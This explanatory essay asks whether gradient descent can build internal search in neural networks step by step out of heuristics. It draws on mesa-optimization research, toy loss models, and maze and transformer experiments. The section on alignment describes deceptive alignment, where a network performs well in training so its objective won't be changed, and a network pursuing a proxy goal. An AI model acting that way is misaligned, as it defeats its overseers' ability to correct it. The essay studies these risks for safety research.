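# Can training build internal search step by step out of useful heuristics?

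## What is internal search, and why does it matter how training gets there?

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a picture of a maze, into an output, such as a move. Its weights, often millions or billions of adjustable numbers, determine what it computes. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They choose a task and a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network does on the task. They then run *gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes the small change to all the weights that lowers the loss fastest. Each step replaces the full list of weights, θ, with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L(θ) is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

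This procedure does not determine how the finished network arrives at its answers. The network may apply many learned rules of thumb, or it may do something closer to deliberation, in which it proposes several possible actions, predicts where they lead, and uses a score to choose among them. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, care about which of these a network does and whether gradient descent can get from rules of thumb to deliberation in small steps.

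### Two ways through a small maze

Suppose the exit of a maze lies due east of the starting square. Two corridors leave the start. The eastern one runs three squares towards the exit and stops at a wall. The northern one leads away from the exit, bends round, and reaches it after nine squares.

A *heuristic* maps features of the current situation directly to an output, without comparing alternatives. "Turn towards the exit" is a heuristic, and in this maze it leads into the dead end. In mazes with few walls, the same rule works well and takes very little computation, so training on such mazes will reward it. Training can also patch the rule by adding a second one, which might respond to a wall three squares to the east by pushing the output towards "north". A network may contain many such narrow rules, whose outputs add up to good performance without any unified algorithm. This is usually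 called a *bag of heuristics*.

A network that uses *internal search* instead generates both routes as candidates, predicts where each one ends, scores the results against an objective (say, fewest steps to the exit) and picks the move with the better score. The east route never reaches the exit and the north route reaches it in nine steps, so the output is "north". The network needs no special rule about walls three squares away, and it would still work if the wall were somewhere else, provided its predictions were right. But search takes a lot of computation. A maze with ten two-way junctions in a row has up to 1,024 routes, and a network that tried them all would spend most of its computation on routes it then discarded.

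A well-patched bag of heuristics could make the same moves as a search on the mazes in the training set, so an observer couldn't tell which was which by watching them play.

### The definition of 2019

For that reason, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, defined an *optimizer* by its internal structure. It must internally search a space of candidates (outputs, policies, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function that the system itself explicitly represents. Their example of something that produces good results without being an optimizer is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no optimization algorithm, because its designer did the optimizing. They draw the same contrast between plants, which mostly carry out heuristics that evolution selected, and humans,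 whose brains also run goal-directed searches.

Gradient descent satisfies the definition, since it searches through possible weights for those with low loss. If it produces a network that also satisfies the definition, there are two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the *base optimizer* and the network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a prefix they say means "below", the opposite of "meta". Each has its own objective. The *base objective* is the loss, or the reward in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by acting and receiving rewards. The *mesa-objective* is whatever the network's internal search uses to score candidates. A mesa-optimizer is the whole network running a search algorithm, not a smaller agent inside it.

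Some systems search because programmers wrote the search. The game-playing program AlphaZero looks ahead through a hand-coded tree search, and training produces only the judgements that guide it. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner in which training shapes more of the process, including how to improve a plan and how to evaluate imagined outcomes. Its designers still fixed the outer loop, which runs the current plan through a predictive model, scores the result, revises the plan and repeats. A loop that forms during training without anyone building it is harder for a theory of training to explain.

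When the term "mesa-optimizer" was new, estimates of how often training produces one were close to guesswork. Evan Hubinger, interviewed on the podcast AXRP in February 2021, said he had no idea how many trained networks were mesa-optimizers and guessed that most were not. He suspected that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, was a collection of heuristics with perhaps a little search. The evidence has changed since then, and by August 2026 the introduction to *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* cited earlier work, as background, for the claim that planning emerges inside networks trained by reinforcement learning.

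The definition of search is imprecise. *Searching for Search*, a 2022 post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, notes that people readily apply the word to hand-written algorithms such as A*, a standard method for finding short paths, but disagree about whether it covers natural selection. The agreed examples generate candidates, evaluate them, and use the evaluations to refine what comes next. But the candidates need not be whole solutions. Someone planning a long trip may start from the constraint that it will need a flight, before considering any complete itinerary. A network that worked this way could be searching even if an investigator found no complete routes among its internal signals. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, another post from alignment researchers, warns against the related assumption that a searching network must contain a separate, identifiable "optimizer module".

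Search can also come in degrees. Ivan Vendrov's 2022 post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses the word only for a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best one, and calls a process more search-like the more candidates it considers. A thermostat, which compares the current temperature with a target and acts on the difference, is at the opposite end of this scale from A*. Degrees matter for any account of gradual growth, because a network could not have a little search if search were all-or-nothing.

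*General-purpose search* is a separate notion, defined by what a process can take as input. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) uses the term for a process that accepts a problem or goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. In the maze, a network that can only look for the exit has the exit built into its computation. A network that takes the target square as an input can use the same machinery to find the exit, a key, or the way back to the start, though a human planner accepts a far wider range of goals. A process can also meet one standard without meeting the other. A brute-force comparison of every route to one fixed exit is plainly search by Vendrov's standard, but it isn't general-purpose. A person who solves many kinds of problem by abstraction and analogy, evaluating only a few dozen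 options, is a general-purpose searcher whom Vendrov would call "not very search-like".

### Representable, reachable, preferred

The question is whether a sequence of small weight changes, each of which lowers the loss, can turn a network that runs on heuristics into one that searches.

Hubinger and colleagues called the underlying property *reachability*. Almost every training method in use is a form of local search, which tries small modifications of the network it already has. Such a method can miss an excellent algorithm if poor ones surround it. They argued that training can produce a mesa-optimizer only if performance rises approximately all the way along some path to it. The path can include small dips, because real training is noisy and can cross them. They thought the size of the dips it can cross was likely to be critical, because a significant portion of an optimization algorithm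 may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. For example, a search that proposes routes but scores them at random does no better than guessing.

Joe Carlsmith applied the same test to a different change in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power. He asked whether gradient descent could turn a network with short-term goals into one with long-term goals, given that the gradient reflects only improvements available from tiny adjustments. He compared the network to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. It seems that no tiny change to the strengths of the man's synapses would make him care chiefly about the distant future. But Carlsmith didn't rely much on this intuition, because it once seemed just as obvious that eyes couldn't evolve, and a network has so many weights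 that there may be a path of small improvements that nobody would think of. For the same reason, failing to imagine a useful half-built search is weak evidence that none exists.

Arguments about learned search often confuse reachability with two other claims. The first is that a network of a given design can *represent* search, meaning that some setting of its weights would carry it out. The second is that training *prefers* search, meaning that when both search and a bag of heuristics are attainable, training settles on search and keeps it. Each claim needs its own evidence. The usual arguments for preference are that search encodes a complicated policy compactly and copes with new situations. Vendrov replies that search uses computation the network could have used for a better policy. None of these arguments shows whether training can reach search.

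Representability is often the easiest of the three to establish, because someone can write down the weights. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) did this by compiling standard graph algorithms into the weights of a graph neural network. These included breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards one layer at a time, and depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up. The compiled networks execute the algorithms exactly. Training the same kind of network by gradient descent worked less well for depth-first search than for breadth-first search, even after the researchers controlled for the length and complexity of the worked examples. They tentatively suggest that gradient descent best learns shallow algorithms whose steps can run in parallel, whereas depth-first search has to take its steps one after another.

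Training may fail to reach even a very simple function that a transformer, the design behind current language models, can compute with suitable weights. *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) proves that, in the setting it considers, training on such functions can use a number of gradient evaluations polynomial in the size of the problem and still leave a large error. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) draws the same distinction between expressibility (whether a transformer can solve a problem at all) and learnability (whether standard methods can train one to do so).

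Graph connectivity is an example of all three properties that is simple enough for proofs. The task is to decide, for every pair of points in a network, whether a path of links joins them. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this perfectly if no two connected points are more than 3^L links apart. The transformer computes powers of the adjacency matrix A, a table with a 1 for each pair of linked points and for each point paired with itself. The entry for points i and j in A^k counts the walks of k steps from i to j, so a positive entry means a path exists. Each layer triples the distance covered, so two layers reach nine links.

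Ye and colleagues then trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but they almost never got a whole graph right when it was made of two separate ten-point chains, even though no path in those chains is longer than nine links. Adding layers and varying the training settings did not fix the problem.

The explanation came from the simplified model, whose weights split into a part that runs the matrix algorithm and a part that predicts two points are connected if both have many links. This second part is a heuristic that happens to work on typical random graphs. The gradient strengthens the heuristic when the training data contain many pairs too far apart for the algorithm to handle. When nearly all pairs are within range, the gradient suppresses the heuristic and strengthens the algorithm. So Ye and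 colleagues removed out-of-range graphs from the training data, and both the simplified and the standard transformers then learned the exact algorithm.

The same design could represent the algorithm in both cases, but training found the algorithm on one set of data and the shortcut on another. Whether training reaches an algorithm therefore depends on the data, the starting weights and the amount of training, and a claim that gradient descent "can" or "cannot" find search means little unless it specifies them. Matrix powering doesn't compare candidates, so the experiment shows that the three claims are distinct but doesn't settle any of them for search.

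### What the route has to do with alignment

A network that searches applies its skill to whatever objective it uses to score options, and that objective may differ from the one its developers trained for. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger gave the example of a network trained on small mazes with a green arrow at every exit, then moved to larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The network might fail to navigate the larger mazes, which is an ordinary failure of skill, or it might find the exit. It might also navigate expertly to the arrow, because reaching the arrow and reaching the exit earned the same rewards in training. A crude rule such as "turn towards the arrow" would often get stuck against a wall in the larger maze, while a good search would find a way around the wall and so could take the network much further towards the wrong goal.

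How search develops affects when such an objective could first appear and what else the network could do by then. Hubinger and colleagues expected local training methods to develop components that depend on few others before components that depend on many, so they inferred that a mesa-optimizer would probably become competent at pursuing proxies, such as the arrow, before its objective matched the developers', if it ever did. They also described *deceptive alignment*, in which a network with a different objective performs well in training so that training won't change that objective. Deceptive alignment requires an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, some model of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end.

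If search grows gradually, weak versions of it should exist before a network could meet all of those conditions. Developers would have time to find the search in saved copies of the network, and further training could still correct its objective. If search appeared suddenly, they would have less time, especially if the network had already learned a lot about its own situation. But gradual growth doesn't guarantee safety. Hubinger and colleagues point out that each small piece of information about the training objective can improve performance by itself, so training could also build up one of the ingredients of deception gradually.

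How training arrives at search may also affect the form the objective takes. Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" goal-directedness, in which a goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, from a "messy" kind built out of locally triggered heuristics and impulses, in which goals, beliefs and skills are hard to separate. Search that grew out of heuristics could plausibly end up messy. Its objective would then be harder to locate and harder for training to change as a whole. Carlsmith does not find messiness reassuring in itself, since human goals are messy too and people still seek power. It is also unclear whether a system needs search to be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search gives a system enough structure to pursue a coherent objective, but conceded in a footnote that it might be neither necessary nor sufficient.

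## Does search need all its parts at once?

To compare the two corridors in the maze, a network needs a *world model*, which predicts what follows from a state or an action (here, where each corridor leads). It also needs an *evaluator*, which scores the predicted results, and a *selection mechanism*, which proposes candidate moves and chooses the one with the better score.

If the world model, the evaluator or the selection mechanism is missing, the other two seem to do nothing for search. Without the world model, the evaluator can score only the current square, which gets the same score whichever corridor comes next. Without the evaluator, the network has two predictions and no basis for ranking them. Without the selection mechanism, the network can score both routes correctly and still turn east, because the scores don't affect its output.

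Search may require a *coordinated jump*, a change in which several parts must improve together before any of them lowers the loss. If a better evaluator helps only once there are predictions to score, and better predictions help only once something scores them, then improving either alone doesn't lower the loss, and gradient descent leaves both as they are. This would be an extreme version of the dip in performance that Hubinger and colleagues thought local training methods might fail to cross.

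### A toy model

The following toy model illustrates the argument and doesn't describe any real network. Give the world model, the evaluator and the selection mechanism strengths a, b and c, where 0 means absent and 1 means fully working. Let the loss be

L = ½(1 − abc)².

The product abc stands for the quality of the search. If any strength is 0, the loss is ½ however good the other two parts are. If all three are 1, the loss is 0. Gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes a at the rate

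da/dt = bc(1 − abc),

and it changes b and c in the same way. The factor bc causes the trouble. The strengths of the other parts multiply the push on each one, so a part gets almost no push while the others are weak.

Suppose each part that training still has to build starts at a strength of 0.01, and every other part is already at full strength because it serves another purpose.

| Parts still to build | Initial growth rate of each | Time until they reach 0.9 |
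|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.0001 | 99.5 |
| Two | 0.01 | 5.3 |
| One | 0.99 | 2.3 |

When all three parts start at the same strength, they stay equal, so each strength s follows ds/dt = s²(1 − s³). Growing from 0.01 to 0.1 takes about 1/0.01 − 1/0.1 = 90 time units, during which the loss falls by only 0.2%. The rest of the growth takes less than ten units. The loss therefore has a long plateau and then a sudden drop, although the strengths grow smoothly throughout.

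With one part already in place, the equation becomes ds/dt = s(1 − s²), and early growth is exponential. Having that part in place makes an even bigger difference when the others start weaker. From 0.001, three parts take about 1,000 time units and two take 7.6. Adding parts also makes the process slower, and four parts that all start at 0.01 take about 5,000 time units.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) analysed the same kind of model, but replaced each strength with a list of numbers. They then looked for the pattern in a small transformer. They trained it on sequences such as picture A, label 0, picture B, label 1, picture A, where the right answer is 0, the label that followed A earlier. The labels change from one sequence to the next, so memorising them doesn't help. The transformer learns a circuit with three parts. The first,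 in the first layer, attaches each picture's identity to the label that comes after it. The second finds the label whose attached picture matches the final picture, and the third copies that label to the output.

For a while the network guessed between the two labels in the sequence and was right half the time. Then its loss dropped suddenly to almost zero. To find out why, Singh and colleagues *clamped* parts of the circuit, making them compute perfectly from the start of training while the network learned the rest. Clamping the first-layer part shortened the drop from about 200,000 iterations to about 75,000. When only the copying part remained to be learned, the loss fell smoothly from the beginning, as it does in the toy model with one part missing.

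Training built this circuit even though its parts depend on one another in the way the coordination argument describes, and the runs took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. The circuit isn't a search, though, because it doesn't predict the consequences of anything. Any one of the eight attention heads (the units that move information between positions) in the network's second layer could learn the job alone, but the network learned faster with all eight available. The toy model has only one copy of each part, so it may overstate how long a large network would take to develop all the parts.

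### A slow start or a barrier

From any positive starting point, the toy model eventually reaches full search, because the slope is tiny but points in the right direction. At a = b = c = 0, every slope is zero, but Singh and colleagues proved that in their version this point is a saddle point, not a minimum. The loss falls if all the parts move together in the right direction, although for a small step it falls only in proportion to the step's cube. A network with random starting weights is unlikely to sit exactly at zero. So multiplying the parts together delays full search, and whether the delay matters depends on how long training runs.

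A true barrier needs something more, such as a threshold. Suppose a weak search changes none of the network's moves, because the heuristics always outweigh it, and it begins to help only once abc, the product of the three parts, exceeds 0.001. If abc starts at 0.000001, the slope is exactly zero, and gradient flow never moves the parts, however long training runs. Random noise, or some other use for the parts, would have to raise abc above the threshold.

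Partial search might instead do harm, by overriding good heuristics with badly scored moves or taking up capacity that the heuristics could have used. Suppose each part adds 0.001 to the loss for every unit of its strength. At the start, strengthening a part reduces the loss at a rate of only 0.0001 per unit, a tenth of what it adds, so training shrinks all three parts. Their strengths would have to start above about 0.032 for them to grow.

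But this barrier disappears if one part is already at full strength. The benefit of strengthening either of the others then starts at 0.01, ten times the penalty. So the coordination argument is much weaker if even one part of search would develop for other reasons before search exists.

### Separate uses for the parts

All three parts seem to have such a reason. Prediction trains a world model. Language models are trained to predict the next word, and some game-playing agents are also trained to predict their next observation. Many reinforcement learning methods train an evaluator, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from the current state, mainly to make the updates less noisy. Even a bag of heuristics needs some form of selection. At the start of the maze, "turn towards the exit" favours east and the patch for the wall favours north, so something has to determine which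 one to follow.

*Convergence Towards World-Models*, an essay on how goal-directed systems might develop, starts with a system that tries random rules linking observations to actions and keeps the ones that earn reward. Each successful rule carries a little information about how observations, actions and rewards are connected, so even crude trial and error builds part of a world model. When many causal steps separate an action from its reward, the best action depends on many intermediate facts. Extending the world model to cover those facts makes better rules possible, so the model and the rules grow together. When two rules conflict, the one with the better record carries more weight.

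On this account, search comes late. A rule might produce a fixed action, look one up in a table, or search the world model for actions that would bring about a particular state. The search might cover only one domain, such as chess, and several rules might later share it.

The essay's explanation of why the ingredients would develop is stronger than its explanation of the last step. Once a network has a good world model, a rule could use it to pick the right action without comparing alternatives. If that rule chose the same moves as search, it would earn the same reward. The essay also acknowledges that a practical search needs some way to guess which actions are worth trying, but leaves that mechanism mostly unexplained. Competing heuristics could supply the first candidates, since each already recommends a move.

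Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network could get all the parts of search together by learning to predict people. People often plan, so predicting them may require the network to represent planning, and it could reuse the same machinery to choose its own outputs. The parts would then already be connected. This leaves most of the problem unsolved, though, because training would still have to build the machinery for predicting a planner.

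Some evidence suggests that models tend to learn a task's components before the task itself. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked when language models became able to do simple tasks and tasks composed from them. Of 76 composite tasks, 54 emerged no earlier than their components. For the other 22, models passed the test for the composite before the test for at least one component, so a task's apparent components aren't always prerequisites for it.

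A combined ability can appear abruptly even if each of its parts is useful on its own. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), a study of image-generating models, proposes that a composed ability needs all its component abilities at once, like a logical AND. If a model has an independent 50% chance of having learned each of three components by some point in training, it has a 12.5% chance of having learned all three. When each chance reaches 90%, the combined chance is 73%. This calculation leaves out any learning needed to connect the components.

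### What still has to be connected

Connecting the parts of search could take considerable work. Training on prediction fits the world model to actions the network took, but search needs it to accept candidate actions as input. Its predictions also have to be in a form the evaluator can use, although the evaluator learned from real states. Each score then has to stay linked to the action that produced it until the network selects an action.

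In a network that runs once from input to output, the evaluator also has to come after the world model and before the layers that choose the move. If the network estimates future reward only at its last layer, the estimate comes too late to affect the choice.

These connections can bring the coordination problem back. Suppose the world model, the evaluator and the selection mechanism are all at full strength, but search also needs three connections that start at 0.01 and help only when all three work. Their strengths follow the same equations as a, b and c, so they also take 99.5 time units, whereas a single missing connection would take 2.3. The reply that the parts have separate uses is therefore convincing only if few connections are missing or if some of them help before the others exist, as might happen if a heuristic took a predicted state as an extra input.

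Singh and colleagues found that a working part can still be hard to connect to the rest of a circuit. They froze the first layer of a fully trained network inside a new network and trained only the later part of the circuit. Learning was fast when the two networks had the same random starting weights, and much slower when they had different ones. Networks with different starting weights store the same information in different internal directions, so the second layer had to learn which directions to read.

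In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a part trained for one purpose can serve another. They again used sequences of pictures and labels, but in their standard data each picture kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore either use the matching circuit described above or remember each picture's label and use the sequence only to narrow down the options. The two strategies shared most of the second layer.

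When the researchers trained a new network on data where memory was useless, it plateaued for a long time. When they gave it a frozen second layer from a network that had ended up relying on memory, it learned the matching strategy quickly. But that donor network had gone through a matching phase, so its second layer might have been left over from then. To rule this out, they trained another donor on data that only memory could solve and borrowed its second layer at different stages. The matching strategy developed only with layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences. The researchers think later layers had become too specialised.

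This supports the claim that separate uses can supply parts for a new strategy, but the part was reusable for only a limited period. Timing also mattered in the full network, where the matching strategy did not appear once the memory strategy had fully formed, even when the researchers switched to data on which both worked. An evaluator might likewise become unusable for search if it specialised so much in the states its heuristics usually reach that it could no longer score predicted states.

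Sometimes the training data do nothing to favour a connection. In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, Rydel (2026) trained small linear networks on facts about which entities are related and how. Each network represented every entity as a position and every relation as a displacement between positions. In the artificial world the facts described, following relation x and then relation y always led to the same entity as following relation z.

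In one experiment, the training facts covered all three relations, but the z facts involved different entities from the x-then-y paths. A network could therefore fit every fact and still get the rule connecting them wrong. The training loss did not depend on this error, so the loss had zero slope in the direction that would have corrected it.

Rydel then added one fact that joined the two ends of an x-then-y path. After 2,000 more passes through the data, the networks got between 77% and 100% of the withheld combinations right, depending on their depth. Copies that continued training without the extra fact got between 3% and 11%. Adding displacements is far simpler than searching, but the experiment shows that training can teach a network each part without pushing it to learn how the parts fit together. For search, training would also need to include situations where checking a prediction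 before moving leads to a better move. It would include none if "turn towards the exit" worked in every training maze.

### When the parts are not separate

Search may not divide into three parts that a network could have or lack independently, though all of this assumes that it does. For example, a planner can work without ever settling on a world model. It keeps a single plan and repeatedly draws several possible models of the world. For each model, it nudges the plan towards whatever would work if that model were true, with bigger nudges for models that better fit past observations. Such a planner may need more computation than an ordinary one, but an investigator would find no stored world model inside it.

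A simpler case is a network that solves mazes by storing an estimate of each open square's distance to the exit. The exit's estimate is fixed at 0, and all the other squares start with a large number. In each round, the network updates each of these other squares to one more than the lowest estimate among its open neighbours. To choose a move, it steps to the neighbour with the lowest estimate. A single operation combines all three parts of search, because the links between neighbours encode the possible moves, the estimates are evaluations, and taking the lowest one is a form of selection. After one round, the squares next to the exit have correct distances, and each further round extends the correct region by one square.

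Here the evaluator doesn't have to be finished before there is a world model to use it with, so treating search as three separate parts and multiplying their strengths would be misleading. Something similar may happen in a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where the same internal signals seem to represent both a partial plan and its value.

However, entanglement doesn't guarantee that search will be easy to learn. If one strength s controlled all three parts of the toy model, learning would be three times as fast, but the loss would still depend on s³. It would be ½(1 − s³)², and s would take about 33 time units to reach 0.9, most of them on the plateau. The plateau goes away only if a weak version of the whole computation already improves some moves, as a single round of the distance rule does for squares beside the exit. Entanglement can also remove the advantage of parts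 having separate uses, because a network can't easily reuse a world model for search if the model's predictions are available only inside some other computation.

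## What would useful half-built search look like?

Training can build search gradually only if each weak, early version already improves some of the network's moves. One plausible series starts with a fixed reaction, adds heuristics, predictions and look-ahead, and ends with a search that accepts any goal. For most of these stages, we can identify which mistakes the new computation removes.

### From reactions to predictions

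A fixed reaction is the same output for every input. If the right first move is "east" in 40% of the training mazes, a network that always outputs "east" is right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing at random among four directions. Training can reach this accuracy by strengthening one output.

Heuristics that depend on context, such as "turn towards the exit", remove mistakes that a fixed rule makes in mazes where the exit is somewhere else. Each new rule helps in the situations that trigger it, so a network can acquire rules one at a time.

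As the heuristics multiply, more of them conflict, and the network needs a way to arbitrate. *Value Formation*, a post by the alignment writer Thane Ruthenis, describes a shared channel through which each heuristic signals how strongly the situation triggers it. The signals can use different scales, so if one heuristic's strength runs from 0 to 10 and another's from 30 to 500, the first loses whenever both fire. Arbitration removes mistakes where the worse of two heuristics wins, and training can improve it gradually by adjusting the strengths.

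In one-step prediction with a score, the network uses a world model f to predict the state f(s, a) that each available action a would lead to from the current state s. It then takes the action whose predicted state has the highest score, V(f(s, a)).

Suppose guards patrol the maze. The square to the north may be empty now and occupied a moment later, so an agent that responds only to the current position will sometimes walk into a guard. Predicting one step ahead removes those mistakes, even if the score depends only on collisions.

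This stage already has a world model, an evaluator and a selection mechanism, but the network may not have to build all three from scratch. A rule against standing next to a guard can score predicted positions as well as real ones, and the network's existing arbitration mechanism can choose among the moves. Prediction can also help before the network compares anything, because a heuristic for avoiding guards can use "a guard is about to enter the north square" as an extra input.

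### A wave through the maze

One-step prediction doesn't help at the start of the maze with two corridors, because neither first step reaches the exit. But the network can repeat a local rule that takes little compute, such as the distance rule, which updates each square's estimate from its neighbours' estimates.

Correct distances spread back from the exit by one square per round. After eight rounds, the first square of the northern corridor holds 8, while the first square of the eastern corridor still holds a large placeholder number. In the ninth round, the start is set to 9, one more than the smaller of these two values, and the northern square is the one to step to. The dead end doesn't affect this result, because correct distances can enter it only through the start.

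Suppose the shortest paths in the training mazes are evenly spread from 1 to 10 squares. Then k rounds solve every maze whose shortest path is at most k squares long, so each round solves another 10% of the mazes, up to ten rounds.

The unfinished wave doesn't interfere with the heuristics, either. Until it reaches the start, the squares next to the start all hold the same placeholder, so the rule favours no direction and the heuristics determine the direction instead. If they get half of the remaining mazes right, the success rate after k rounds is 50% plus 5k percentage points, which still rises with every round.

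This smooth improvement depends on the mazes having a mix of path lengths. If every path were 10 squares long, no maze would be solved until the tenth round, which would solve them all. Short paths give the network something easy to learn first. The first round solves only mazes in which the exit is next to the start, and the rule "if the exit is next to you, step onto it" solves those too.

Gradient descent usually can't add rounds, because designers fix the number of layers or iterations, but it can strengthen the signal that each round passes on. *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) describes networks with a built-in planning module that updates each square's value from nearby values. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) adapts the design to grid worlds. In the version given in *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020), a number p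 at each location controls how much of a neighbour's value passes through it.

After adding 1 to every value to simplify the formula, the goal has value 1 and every other square starts at 0. In each round, a square's new value is

u = p × (the highest value among its neighbours),

unless its old value was higher. With the same p along the whole path, a square d steps from the goal ends up with the value p^d. Suppose this signal must exceed 0.1 to affect the move. It then reaches three squares when p is 0.5, six when p is 0.7, and ten when p is 0.8. Gradually raising one number therefore takes the network from three tenths of the mazes to all of them. But the designers supplied the local updates and the step that takes the highest value, so this example doesn't explain how a network without them would start.

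### One rule or ten copies

A recurrent network applies the same block of weights repeatedly. If training finds the distance rule once, the network can use it in every round, and mazes of every length help improve the same weights. *Searching for Search* points out that a network whose layers each have their own weights has to learn a subroutine separately in each place it uses it.

If path lengths are evenly spread, the tenth copy of the rule affects only a tenth of the mazes, so the training signal for building it is weak. The network can still build the copies gradually, because each one solves another tenth of the mazes if the other layers don't change the estimates, but it has to learn the same rule ten times.

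Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, compared recurrent networks, which reuse a block of layers, with networks whose layers have separate weights. They trained both on 50,000 small mazes, without building in a distance rule, and tested them on larger ones. Both designs solved more than 97% of new mazes of the training size, so a network can learn to solve small mazes without sharing weights between layers. On the larger mazes, recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half, and more than 70% with five extra iterations at test time. Networks with separate layers have no block to repeat, so they can't run extra iterations in this way. At a matched depth of 44 layers, without extra iterations, recurrent networks solved 30% of the larger mazes and networks with separate layers solved 23%.

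In one example, the recurrent network's output showed two routes leaving the start after four iterations and only the correct path after seven. The network may have been comparing routes, but it could also have found the path by repeatedly erasing dead ends, without scoring any alternatives, because the maze generator leaves only one route between any two squares.

### Look-ahead with an unreliable model

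A wave suits problems the network can lay out as a map. In other problems, the network may have to simulate a sequence of actions, feeding each predicted state back into its world model to get the next one. *Fixed-depth look-ahead* does this for a set number of steps and then scores the result. It prevents mistakes whose consequences appear within those steps, such as entering a three-square dead end.

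The case for gradual growth is harder to make here, because an early world model will be inaccurate. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time at each step, and its errors are independent. A five-step look-ahead then gets every step right in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of cases. If a heuristic already chooses the right move in 70% of cases, replacing it with look-ahead makes the network worse. Look-ahead matches the heuristic at about 93% accuracy per step and beats it at 95%, where all five steps are right in 77% of cases.

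| Accuracy per step | Three steps all right | Five steps all right | Ten steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 98% | 94% | 90% | 82% |

A dip like this could stop gradient descent. While the world model's accuracy was below 93%, training would reduce the influence of look-ahead. If only look-ahead used the world model, improving the model would then no longer reduce the loss, and its accuracy might never reach 93%.

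Real errors can compound faster than in this example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rough bound for a model whose one-step error is at most ε, in a world where each step can multiply an existing error by L. If L is greater than 1, the error after H steps can grow roughly in proportion to εL^H/(L − 1). With L = 2 and H = 5, that is 32 times the one-step error.

A search can also exploit errors in its model. Suppose each simulated route has a 10% chance of showing a gap in a wall that is actually solid. A search that compares ten such routes has a 65% chance of finding at least one false shortcut, and if it selects the shortest route, it is likely to choose that one.

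However, the 59% figure holds only if look-ahead picks the wrong move whenever any prediction is wrong. Some errors don't matter, such as misplacing a guard in a distant corridor. If look-ahead still chose the right move in more than about 27% of the cases with an error, it would beat the 70% heuristic and there would be no dip.

The network could also start by looking fewer steps ahead. At 90% accuracy per step, all three steps of a three-step search are correct 73% of the time, which is slightly better than the heuristic. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies this trade-off between looking further ahead and accumulating errors. It uses a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. At γ = 0, a planner considers only the immediate reward. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count for almost as much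 as immediate ones.

They generated small random problems with ten states and two actions, estimated a model of each from limited data, and planned with different values of γ. They judged all the plans by the same far-sighted standard, γ = 0.99. Planning with a lower γ could still give better results, and the best value tended to rise with more data. They attribute this to longer horizons allowing more policies to be optimal, which gives the planner more opportunities to fit errors in its model. In a problem of this size, only one of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal when γ = 0 and no rewards are tied, but at least 256 can be when γ is close enough to 1.

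Because γ can change by any small amount, look-ahead could lengthen smoothly as the world model improved. But the researchers set γ themselves, so they didn't test whether gradient descent would lengthen a network's internal look-ahead this way.

The later steps may also help less than the earlier ones. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) reports shrinking gains from longer look-ahead in continuous control tasks, even with a perfect model. Those methods use look-ahead to improve learning rather than to choose each move, but the result is still a reason to doubt that every added step of search would help as much as every added round does in the evenly mixed mazes.

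### Avoiding the dip

Look-ahead can be useful even if it decides only some moves. Suppose the heuristic clearly favors one move in half of all situations, where it is right 90% of the time, and rates two moves about equally in the other half, where it is right 50% of the time. Its overall success rate is 70%. If look-ahead is right 59% of the time in both halves, using it for every move lowers the overall rate to 59%. Using it only when the heuristic rates two moves about equally raises the overall rate to 74.5%.

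As the world model improves, look-ahead becomes useful for more decisions. At 95% accuracy per step, using it only in the difficult half raises overall success to about 84%. Using it in the easy half as well helps only when look-ahead is right more than 90% of the time, which requires about 98% accuracy per step.

A small fixed weight on look-ahead could produce roughly this division of labour. If the heuristic's scores for the top moves are either nearly equal or far apart, a weak signal from look-ahead will change the move only when they are nearly equal. A weight that varies with the situation could do better, but the network would need some indication of when its predictions are reliable.

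Engineers have built systems that adjust in this way. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system to estimate how quickly its model's errors build up around each state, and used that estimate to set the planning horizon there. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* (2018) describes a method that blends predictions of several lengths and favours the less uncertain ones. An earlier method that used a fixed length diverged in a toy environment when its model was noisy.

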